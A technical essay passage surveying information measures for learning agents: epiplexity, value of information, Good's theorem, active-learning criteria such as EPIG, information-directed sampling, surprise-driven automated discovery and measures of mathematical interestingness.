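The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. At the minimum, each term gets a name:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Suppose the data are 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program that treats the coin as fair needs 1,000 bits to encode the flips. Adding the number 0.9 to the program takes perhaps ten bits and reduces the encoding of the flips to 469 bits, so the best program includes it. A program that stored the actual flips would be much longer and save nothing overall. Minimizing the total length therefore puts a regularity into the program only if doing so shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the program.

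The time limit changes the treatment of pseudorandom data. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator stretches a random seed to n bits, then for observers limited to polynomial time

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from coin flips. For a secure generator, ε is negligible. The output therefore has almost as much time-bounded entropy as real coin flips and almost no epiplexity. Its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

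The proof shows that any good model could be used to tell the generator's output from coin flips. Because probabilities add up to 1, a model can assign a probability of 2^(t−n) or more to at most 2^(n−t) of the n-bit strings, and coin flips produce one of these strings with probability at most 2^(−t). If the generator produced them noticeably more often, checking the model's probabilities would distinguish it from a coin, which its security rules out. So no fast model can encode the output in much less than n bits on average. A short program that models fair coin flips already achieves a total description length of about n bits, so the best model can contain almost no structure.

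### What the theorems leave open

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no exact limit for a 128-bit seed and a particular computer.

The theorem also averages over randomly chosen seeds, which is a more awkward condition. If a source always uses the same seed, the best program can contain it. The time-bounded entropy of a million-bit stream then falls to about zero, and its epiplexity is the length of the generator plus 128 bits for the seed. No realistic learner could find that program by studying the stream. Finzi and colleagues criticise an earlier measure, V-entropy, for limiting the time a model takes to make predictions but not the time needed to find the model. They include training time in their own estimates, but their formal definition lets a program contain the seed from the start.

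The same problem affects their proof that epiplexity can grow without limit. Assuming one-way functions exist, they show that some n-bit sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. Each source prints a random number, followed by the same number scrambled with a fixed secret key. A program containing the key can predict the second part from the first, and a counting argument shows that for some keys, every very short program does worse. The structure in this example is information about a secret key that a learner with limited time cannot recover.

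Logarithmic growth is also very slow. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and that of a trillion is about 40. Finzi and colleagues note that the growth they estimate for natural data is far faster. The theorem shows that high epiplexity is possible, but the evidence that text or images have much of it comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overestimate what it has learned, because much of that space may hold nothing useful. They instead describe how the network was trained. Their simpler estimate is

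S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(zᵢ)]

where zᵢ is the i-th training example, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the final network. The terms are losses, so the sum is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level.

If a network's loss falls steadily from 8 bits per symbol to 3 over the first million symbols and then stays there, the area between the loss curve and its final level is a triangle of 2.5 million bits. The area is zero for coin flips, because the loss stays flat, and small for a constant stream, because the loss drops almost at once.

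A network that took twice as long to learn the same pattern would have twice the area. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the network size and training settings that give the shortest total description, but the estimate still depends on how well the network learns. The derivation also assumes that the description length of the data given the model can be subtracted from that of the data and model together. That rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity but fails when programs have a time limit. Both description lengths are also upper bounds, so their difference need not be an upper bound. For these reasons, Finzi and colleagues call the estimate heuristic.

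They also developed a stricter method, requential coding, in which a teacher network trains on the real data and generates synthetic examples for a student network. Someone who has a copy of the student can reconstruct each example from a message whose length is about the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Together, these messages fully specify the final student without encoding the random details of the examples. Requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the simpler method. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly, so the simpler one is better suited to comparing datasets than to stating how many bits of structure one contains.

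### The four test streams

The measures give the following approximate scores, in bits, for a million bits of each stream. The coin in stream (c) lands heads nine times in ten. The scores exclude the short fixed code that any program needs.

| | (a) Constant | (b) Fair coin | (c) Unknown bias | (d) Keyed, random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 0 | 1,000,000 | 469,000 | 128 plus the generator |
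| Sophistication | 0 | 0 | about 10 | length of the generator |
| Predictive information | 0 | 0 | about 9 | 128 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 0 | 1,000,000 | 469,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 |

Sophistication counts the generator as the structure in the keyed stream and the seed as a random choice. Predictive information includes the seed, because an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from past bits and use it to predict the rest. Only epiplexity and time-bounded entropy classify the keyed stream as noise, as an agent without the seed would.

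The range for the unknown-bias coin reflects an ambiguity in the definition. A program can store the bias to about three decimal places, which takes 10 bits, or it can estimate the bias while reading the flips. The total number of bits is nearly the same, but in the second case the bits for the bias count as entropy instead of epiplexity. Either way, the stream has very low epiplexity. This seems right for a source with only one number to learn, but it means an agent seeking high epiplexity would have little reason to watch the coin, even if it planned to bet on it.

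### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later. They estimated the information in 100 million symbols of output for three rules.

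Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the starting row shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the networks made no progress, and entropy was high with almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways. The networks' loss kept falling as training continued, and entropy was moderate and epiplexity high.

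The programs for the three rules are almost identical in length, and each runs for the same number of steps, so Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish their outputs once the starting rows are known. The experiment is good evidence that the estimate separates simple, random and structured data when the answer is fairly clear in advance.

A network can also learn more than is in the program that generated its data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The generating program only had to run the rule and delete some cells, but the network also had to work out what the hidden cells could have been. Epiplexity rose as they hid more cells, and the computing the network needed grew exponentially.

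A learner with more computing power may need to learn less structure. Networks that predicted the state of rule 54 after 64 steps directly had to learn how many different patterns move and collide. Their epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Beyond a certain compute budget, writing out 16 intermediate states became more efficient, probably because the network could then simulate the rule. Total description length and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Similarly, a player with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess using a short program that searches every line of play, while a player with less needs a large store of chess knowledge.

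This makes epiplexity depend on both the data and the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies the measure to markets and argues that prices can be noise to one investor but have learnable structure for another. An agent therefore can't rely on an epiplexity score calculated with a network much larger or smaller than its own.

### Chess games in two orders

The amount of structure a network learns can also depend on the order in which it sees the data. Finzi and colleagues took chess games from Lichess and wrote each one in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final board. Both versions contain the same information. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but guessing the moves from the board requires reasoning about how the position could have arisen.

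The experiment used networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion symbols. With enough computing power, the board-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict but the networks learned more from it. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns.

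To test whether the extra structure was useful, they trained networks of 10 million parameters on a further 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Networks trained on the two versions had similar accuracy on difficult chess puzzles. The network trained on the board-first version was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. However, this task also presented the board before asking for an answer, so some of the advantage may have come from the familiar format. The experiment did not separate this effect from a better understanding of chess.

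### Does high epiplexity help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that structure learned from one kind of data can be reused elsewhere, which might explain why training on text helps with so many tasks. They estimated that, for the same computing budget, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly exact pixel values.

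They extended the comparison to larger datasets using published formulas for how loss falls with more data. For data of D symbols and very large networks, the simpler estimate becomes

S = [β / (1 − β)] × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β describes how quickly the loss falls and D₀ is a constant for each kind of data. Their figures for text, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, give about 90 billion bits for a trillion symbols, or around 3% of the total information. The same number of symbols from 32 × 32 images gives about 5 billion bits. These figures inherit the weaknesses of the simpler estimate and assume that the formulas hold at this scale.

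Finzi and colleagues also looked at ADO, an existing method for choosing training text from the sources on which a language model's loss is falling fastest. On a text collection called The Pile, ADO led to higher epiplexity and better results on new tasks than ordinary sampling. In a follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained only on The Pile's largest part, ordinary web text, did better than one trained with ADO. The Pile may therefore be a poor test, because ADO's earlier success may have had more to do with how much web text it chose than with epiplexity.

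The follow-up shares two authors with the original paper but calls its claim about new tasks "largely untested". Its authors trained a separate model on each of five parts of The Pile and tested all five models on seven sets of questions. Epiplexity and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.05), which is suggestive but based on only five points. The parts included code and scientific papers, so the result could also reflect how closely each part resembled the everyday language of the questions.

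Su and colleagues then used epiplexity to choose the training data. Their program samples more from the sources it predicts will add most to the estimate. They tested it on a different collection, with 30 sources of more equal size. Models with 124 million parameters averaged 39.5% accuracy on ten tasks with this method, 39.4% with ADO and 38.7% with ordinary sampling. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 43.3%, 42.8% and 42.2%. The improvement over ADO was small in the larger models, and there was essentially none in the smaller ones.

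Su and colleagues also trained one language model to write text for another to learn from. The writer's reward was the fall in the learner's loss on all the text written so far, which closely resembles compression progress. When they rewarded improvement on only the newest batch, the writer's text drifted towards noise. When they rewarded predictability, the writer repeated itself, and 47% of its four-symbol sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real text. The reward based on epiplexity avoided both problems.

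The benefit for the learner was less clear. Its average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from an untrained writer raised it to 76.0, so most of the improvement came from the learner's extra training. Training on any of the synthetic text also made the learner slightly worse at predicting real text. Su and colleagues note that their models were small and that maximising their convenient substitute for epiplexity is not guaranteed to maximise epiplexity itself.

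Even a perfect estimate of the structure in data would not show whether that structure is relevant to an agent's task. In Noguer i Alonso's version for investors, the investor chooses a target in advance, such as next month's losses. The score counts only the bits that improve predictions of that target beyond an existing benchmark, minus the bits needed to describe the model. It therefore depends on the investor's choice of target as well as on the structure in the data.

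## Information that matters for decisions

Noguer i Alonso's investor chooses a target before scoring any data. Decision theorists go further and score an observation by how much it improves a choice the agent has to make. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this idea in 1966, and *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study back to David Blackwell's earlier work on comparing experiments. The value of information is

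value = Σ p(e) max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

where e runs over the possible observations, each maximum is over the available actions a, and EU is expected utility, the payoff of an action averaged over the agent's beliefs.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by being caught in the rain without one, and the chance of rain is 0.5. It would lose 2 on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so it carries the umbrella and loses 1. If it knew the weather in advance, it would carry the umbrella only on wet days and lose 0.5 on average. One bit about the weather is therefore worth 0.5. Learning which of 1,024 equally likely lottery tickets won provides ten bits, but they are worth nothing to someone who holds no ticket.

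Even information about the right subject can be worthless. The agent should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/4. A forecast that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits, but it never changes the decision, because a forecast of dry weather still leaves a 30% chance of rain. *Revelation Control* (2026) makes the general point that information can improve predictions and have no value for the available actions. Two such forecasts with independent errors are worth 0.11 together, although each is worth nothing alone. When both predict dry weather, the chance of rain falls to 16% and the agent can leave the umbrella behind.

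Observing any of the four test streams has no value until a decision depends on it. Suppose someone offers the agent an even-money bet of 1 unit on the next bit and lets it choose the side. With the unknown-bias coin, the agent expects to break even at first. After one flip, it gives a probability of 2/3 to the side that came up and expects to win 1/3 of a unit, so the flip was worth 1/3. Watching the fair coin, or the keyed stream without the seed, is still worth nothing, although the seed would be worth 1 unit per bet. Watching the constant stream again is also worth nothing to an agent that already expects zeros, because it wins every bet anyway.

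### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof. An agent that acts immediately has to choose one action for all possible observations, so its expected utility is

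max Σ p(e) EU(a | e)

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation, which gives

Σ p(e) max EU(a | e)

The second quantity can't be lower than the first, because the informed agent can always take the action it would have taken without the information. In the umbrella example, the two quantities are −1 and −0.5.

The proof assumes that looking takes no time, money or effort and does not affect how good any action would be in a given state of the world. It also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

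Schwarz argues that the conclusion can fail even for agents that reason in this way. In one of his cases, adapted from Bradley and Steele, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after learning who the villain is. In another, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take without reading a note about where the money is, and put $1 in that box. You are 90% confident that the note is accurate. You get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you do, you will follow it and get 90 cents on average. The second case assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause.

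One can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different action from reading an unspoiled one. According to Schwarz, the reader learns both who the villain is and that they now know it, and the second fact ruins the book. In both cases, looking does more than inform the agent. The theorem remains a good guide to ordinary observations, such as checking the weather, but it shows only that looking does no harm, so an agent with time for ten observations out of thousands still has to rank them.

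### Ranking observations by information gain

Information gain correctly ranks observations when an agent must assign probabilities to the possible values of a quantity and its loss is the surprisal of the true value. For this case, Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the value of one more observation equals the expected information gain about that quantity.

For other decisions, the ranking can be arbitrarily bad. Tuisov's example has two hidden bits that the agent must guess. Suppose the first is a fair coin flip with a penalty of 0.001 for a wrong guess, while the second has a 10% chance of being 1 and a penalty of 1. Revealing the first bit provides 1 bit of information and reduces the average penalty by 0.0005. Revealing the second provides only 0.47 bits but reduces the average penalty by 0.1, which is 200 times as much. Measuring information about the best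 decision gives the same ranking, because the best decision is to guess both bits correctly.

Information gain does limit how valuable an observation can be. If losses lie between 0 and L and depend only on the quantity the agent is learning about, Tuisov proves that

value ≤ L √(I / 2)

where I is the expected information gain in natural units. In the umbrella example, where L is 4, an observation that provides 0.001 units can't be worth more than 0.09. A low information gain is therefore a good reason to skip an observation, but a high one is not enough reason to make it.

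### Learning about parameters or about predictions

The same gap appears in statistics when an agent chooses which data to collect for a model. Suppose it is fitting a straight line through the origin, and its prior on the slope and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1. A measurement at x provides ½ log₂(1 + x²) bits about the slope, which is 0.5 bits at x = 1 and 3.3 bits at x = 10. An agent that maximises information about the slope will therefore measure as far out as it can. That choice is sensible if the relationship is a straight line, but if it bends at x = 5, the distant measurements will give poor predictions near x = 1.

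David MacKay analysed such choices in his 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He derived three criteria for different learning goals and warned that all three assume the true hypothesis is among those considered. One criterion measures information about predictions instead of parameters, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) credits it as the origin of what is now called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG.

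Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, developed EPIG as an alternative to BALD, which maximises expected information gain about parameters. For a candidate x with unknown label y, it is

EPIG(x) = E[H(y\*) − H(y\* | y)]

where y\* is the label of an input drawn at random from those the agent will need to predict. The formula gives the average reduction in uncertainty about a future prediction. In a follow-up, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that EPIG is never larger than the information gain about the parameters.

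The information useful for a decision can be far less than the total information gained. The 2023 paper gives an example with a flexible model of smooth curves, in which measurements at one point reveal almost nothing about distant points. Suppose the agent needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but takes 100 measurements at inputs 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000. Each measurement provides about half a bit, so the agent gains about 50 bits of information on the curve but practically nothing on the part it needs.

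Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the methods on sorting points on a plane into two classes. Each method could select up to 50 points to be labelled from a pool of 100,000, and the test was repeated 100 times. BALD led to less accurate predictions than choosing points at random, because it favoured points at the extremes. A larger pool made BALD worse, since it contained more outliers. EPIG led to much more accurate predictions than BALD.

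They also tested image classifiers with a budget of 300 labels. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. On three other standard datasets, of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG did better in some cases and about equally well in others.

*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) reports final accuracies for EPIG and BALD on 11 datasets of tables, text and images, averaged over ten runs. EPIG was more accurate on nine datasets, by up to 8.6 percentage points, and less accurate on the other two, by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Its mean accuracy across all 11 was 78.9%, compared with 75.7% for BALD.

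EPIG still relies on the model's own forecasts of what it will learn, which are poor when it has little data. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, tested a version of EPIG on 20 datasets with a model that learns from labelled examples in its input, without retraining. A rule that spread its choices over different kinds of example did better for roughly the first 50 labels. The EPIG version overtook it at about 60 labels and had the best score when labelling stopped, usually at 100. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.578, against 0.549 for the spreading rule and 0.536 for random choice.

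Frey also tried a much simpler rule, which finds the future inputs for which the model's predictions are least certain and labels their nearest neighbours. It scored 0.570 and ran about eight times faster than the EPIG version. The difference in scores could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing where predictions will be needed, not from calculating the information gain exactly. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes another limitation of EPIG, which in the form used there ignores how data help to set a model's hyperparameters, such as the assumed smoothness of a curve.

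### Learning while earning rewards

Many agents have to earn rewards while they are still learning which action is best. The cost of exploring is then regret, the difference between the reward from the best action and the reward from the action taken. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose choosing actions at random, with probabilities that minimise

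(expected regret)² / information gain about the best action

An action's ratio is low if the action is probably good or reveals a lot about which action is best, and high otherwise.

Suppose one of 1,000 buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra button gives at most 1/2, but the exact amount identifies the winning button. Two popular methods, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, only choose actions that might be the best. They never press the extra button, so they press about 500 wrong buttons on average before finding the winner. Information-directed sampling presses the extra button once and then the winner every time.

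Measuring information about the best action also keeps the agent from giving up reward to learn irrelevant facts. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display any number of products and wants each customer to find their favourite. The best policy is to display everything. A program rewarded for learning the customer's full ranking could instead hide the favourite to find out which product comes second, then hide that one too. Information-directed sampling displays everything, because the best action is already known and hiding products would reveal nothing more about it.

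Information-directed sampling also handles information that becomes useful only when combined, like the two weather forecasts. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time. A second has a 20% chance of being a good machine that pays out 3/4 of the time, and otherwise pays out 1/4 of the time. One win raises the second machine's expected payout from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below the first machine's 0.50. A second win would raise it to 0.60, enough to change the agent's choice. The knowledge gradient, a rule that values an observation by its effect on the next choice, assigns no value to trying the second machine once, so an agent following it may never try that machine. An agent using information-directed sampling always has some chance of trying it, because each result is evidence about which machine is better.

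Russo and Van Roy prove that total expected regret over T steps is at most √(ΨHT), where Ψ is the average ratio and H is the agent's initial uncertainty about the best action, measured in nats. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Ψ is at most half the number of actions. With ten actions that are equally likely to be best, total expected regret over 10,000 steps is at most about 339, or 0.03 per step. The guarantee assumes that the agent's prior is correct and that the agent knows how to convert outcomes into rewards.

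### When the agent does not know its future tasks

Calculating the value of information requires a list of actions and their payoffs. A child does not have one, and neither does a robot exploring a building before it has a task. Researchers developed novelty, information gain and learning progress partly for such agents, because these measures can be calculated without a task.

One reply is that an agent can use a probability distribution over possible tasks. If it will know its task by the time it has to act, the value of an observation is

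expected value = Σ π(t) × value for task t

where π(t) is the probability of task t. If there is only a 20% chance that the agent will go out, for example, knowing the weather is worth 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Adding a separate task can never reduce the value of information. De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus an independent problem, with the payoffs added together. Giving an agent more options within the same task, however, can reduce the value of information. If the agent with the umbrella could also wear a raincoat that lowers its payoff by 0.1 and keeps it completely dry, the value of knowing the weather would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

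It is harder to say where the distribution over tasks would come from. A designer can write it down, but then the designer is deciding what is worth learning, as with Looks's weights for compression progress. A designer who treats every question about the world as relevant still makes that choice. By Tuisov's theorem, an agent that maximises information gain about all its parameters behaves as if its task were to state probabilities for every one of them, with surprisal as the penalty. A designer who uses information gain therefore makes an implicit assumption about future tasks that is odd for most agents.

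The agent could also assume that its future tasks will resemble the data around it. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this by drawing EPIG's target inputs from the unlabelled pool instead of the actual task. EPIG still performed well, even when only two of the ten digits in the pool mattered. This suggests that a rough guess about future tasks can be good enough, although a fifth of that pool was relevant to the task.

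A record of past tasks is another possible source. It should work well for a delivery robot whose next month will resemble its last, but less well for an agent whose tasks depend on what it has already learned. For example, people don't ask someone who has never studied a language to translate it, so that person's record would suggest the language isn't worth learning.

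## Surprise and interestingness in automated discovery

A researcher with a new dataset and no particular question is like an agent that does not know its future tasks. Language models can propose hypotheses, write code to test them and interpret the results much faster than people can read the output, so a large part of the remaining difficulty is choosing what to test.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, made this choice by information gain, which they call Bayesian surprise. Their system receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, for example that fish evolve at similar rates in neighbouring South American river basins. Further calls to the model plan a test, write and run the code, and check the analysis. The system scores the hypothesis by how much the result changed the model's belief in it.

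### From sampled answers to a surprise score

The program estimates belief by asking the same question many times. It asks the language model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts k₁ "true" answers, then asks n more times with the test results in the prompt and counts k₂. In the main experiments the model was GPT-4o and n was 30. The two beliefs are

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

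where Beta(a, b) is the belief of an agent that started with a uniform prior about a coin and has seen a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails. Its mean is a/(a + b). The score is

surprise = D(after ‖ before)

This score is positive even when the answers stay the same. Suppose the model answers "true" 30 out of 30 times both before and after the test. The formula treats the second set of answers as new evidence, so the belief narrows from Beta(31, 1) to Beta(61, 1) and the score is 0.27 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count a result as surprising only if the mean belief moves from one side of 1/2 to the other. The search receives a reward of 1 for such a result and 0 otherwise.

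The filter can reward a small change in belief but not a much larger one. If the model answers "true" 30 times before the test and only once after it, the mean falls from 0.97 to 0.52. The raw score is 26 bits, but the reward is 0 because the mean has not crossed 1/2. If the number of "true" answers goes from 16 to 13, the mean falls from 0.53 to 0.48 and the reward is 1, although the raw score is only 0.34 bits. In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in mean belief, made the reward grow with the size of the change, and replaced the true-or-false answers with five grades from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

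Using only the answers given after the test can discard the model's initial belief. Agarwal and colleagues found this with the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, for which GPT-4o initially gave a mean belief of 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, the mean fell to 0.51, about what balanced evidence would give with no prior belief. Combining the answers from before and after gave 0.74.

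### Searching for surprising results

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and the language model sees all the results on that branch before proposing it. To decide which branch to extend, the program looks for the highest value of

(surprising results in the branch / N) + C √(2 log N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch it grew from, and C sets how much the program explores. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried.

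Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the language model than rival searches did, and came first on 17 datasets. One rival search proposed every hypothesis independently, and another always extended the most successful branch. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, replaced GPT-4o, always extending the most successful branch worked equally well.

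Three raters assessed each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets to test whether hypotheses that surprised the model also surprised people. When the search rewarded information gain, which measures how much the model's beliefs changed, 67% of the hypotheses it found surprised the raters. The figure was 11% when the search rewarded the model for calling a hypothesis surprising, 15% for calling it interesting, and 21% for calling it useful.

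However, raters did not find the hypotheses from the search for surprise more interesting or useful than those from the other three searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave them an average of 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 and 0.78 to 0.80 for the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. It is also possible that the raters understood the questions well enough but did not find surprising hypotheses more worthwhile.

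The paper calls the raters domain experts, but some knew little about the subject of the dataset. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject and came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Half of them finished a set of 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes or less. The raters reported how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so "surprising" here seems to mean that the result contradicted the rater's belief.

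### Updating beliefs as discoveries accumulate

AutoDiscovery elicits the model's initial belief without taking earlier tests into account. If it finds that income predicts savings in one age group, it can count the same pattern in the next group as surprising again. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues corrected this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026) by showing the model related earlier findings before eliciting its initial belief. They counted a result as surprising if it then moved the mean belief by at least 0.3.

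In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the original method recorded 85 surprises on average. Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results reduced this by 32, or 37%. Showing it the entire history reduced it by only 28 and cost much more. The 37% is a net reduction. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings also misled the model in some cases, creating new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

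Agarwal and colleagues also showed experts in neuroscience and social science 50 hypotheses each, along with related earlier findings. The experts judged the earlier findings informative for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising, and for 8 of the 32 in social science. These numbers are small, and an informative finding need not imply the later one, but they suggest the repetition was real.

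Using the updated beliefs as the reward did not change how many surprises the search found. Only changing how the program picked the next hypothesis helped. The new version discards duplicates, skips hypotheses for which earlier findings have already moved the model's belief by more than 0.2, and prefers those least similar to what it has tested. Over 500 hypotheses, this produced 31% more surprises, counted with updated beliefs, or about 41 per run. Discarding duplicates accounts for about half the gain. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method may also skip questions that are worth revisiting because the evidence on them conflicts.

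### Ignorance and faulty experiments

A fact can surprise a model because it is new to science or only because it is new to the model. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to expand the model's own knowledge, which they expect to approach human knowledge. The raters are only a partial check, since a result can surprise both a language model and an engineer but be familiar to specialists. Five of the datasets came from a benchmark built from published papers, so some of the findings may already have been published. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the scientific literature and its citations when calculating surprise.

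Errors in the tests are a more serious problem, because a search for surprise also selects for errors. Suppose a model correctly gives each of many hypotheses a 95% chance of being true, and each test gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. A test then correctly rejects a hypothesis with probability 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, and wrongly rejects one with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. About 28% of the surprising results are therefore wrong, compared with 0.1% of the expected ones.

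Agarwal and colleagues had annotators check a sample of 175 tests, and about 98% were judged suitable for their hypotheses and faithfully carried out. But the sample came from a single dataset, and a well-executed test can still give the wrong answer. Many of the surprises were hypotheses that the model believed until the data failed to support them, which can happen because there are too few data. In one example, a test for an interaction between education and brain pathology in the memory scores of 80 people found none, and the statistical software warned that the variables may overlap too much to separate their effects. Repeating surprising tests on data held back from the search would catch some of these errors, but not those caused by a flaw in the whole dataset.

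Another approach is to calculate information gain without asking the language model what it believes. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, have the model propose equations, while a separate program fits them to the data and works out how probable each one is. For example, a drug may slow an enzyme by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or by attaching elsewhere. Both equations may fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when there is a lot of that molecule. The program chooses the experiment with the highest

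expected gain = information about which equation is right + information about its parameters

On four sets of simulated problems, this method ended with lower prediction errors than asking the language model to choose the experiments and predict the outcomes. The model may still leave the right equation off the list out of ignorance, but that ignorance no longer counts as surprise. The method works only for hypotheses that can be written as equations with explicit probabilities, which excludes many of the questions AutoDiscovery explores.

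### Measures of interest in mathematics

A proof checker can remove most of the doubt about whether a mathematical result is true, but not about whether it is interesting. If a program lists every consequence of some axioms, a mathematician would want to read almost none of them.

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, used 243 hand-written rules in the 1970s to explore elementary set theory and number theory. Some of them rated a concept by how many examples it had or by its links to other interesting concepts, and AM used the ratings to decide what to explore next. It rediscovered the prime numbers. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, used a shorter list of general measures, including:

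- applicability, the share of known cases that are examples of the concept
- comprehensibility, one divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept
- parsimony, which is higher for concepts with fewer inputs
- productivity, the share of other concepts built from this one
- novelty, which depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples

Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 10 are perfect squares and 25 are prime, so the two concepts have applicabilities of 0.1 and 0.25. It is hard to say why either value should matter, and the designers had to choose how much weight to give each measure.

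*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for a measure of interestingness. The system builds new concepts from old ones using a few rules. For instance, it can define "x divides y" from multiplication by requiring that some number z satisfies x × z = y. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and the scores guide what the system builds next. The search keeps the programs that lead the system to the most items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook, and the language model writes variations of those programs.

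When the system started with basic arithmetic and had 60 seconds per attempt, it reached an average of 4.4 items on the list by choosing at random, 5.1 using HR's novelty measure and 8.6 using comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures. Programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution averaged 6.5, while the best evolved programs averaged 22.4. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried extracting useful pieces of code from successful programs for later ones to reuse. This raised the average to 24.0, though results varied widely between runs, and it lowered the average when the system began from two other starting points.

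Evolution clearly improved on the hand-made measures at this task, although even the best programs found only about an eighth of the list. They also rated equality too highly, which led to many empty or redundant statements. The larger limitation is that scoring programs by how much of a textbook they rediscover trains them to retrace it, so their measure of interest may not apply to mathematics that nobody has written down.

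### Which theorems mathematicians single out

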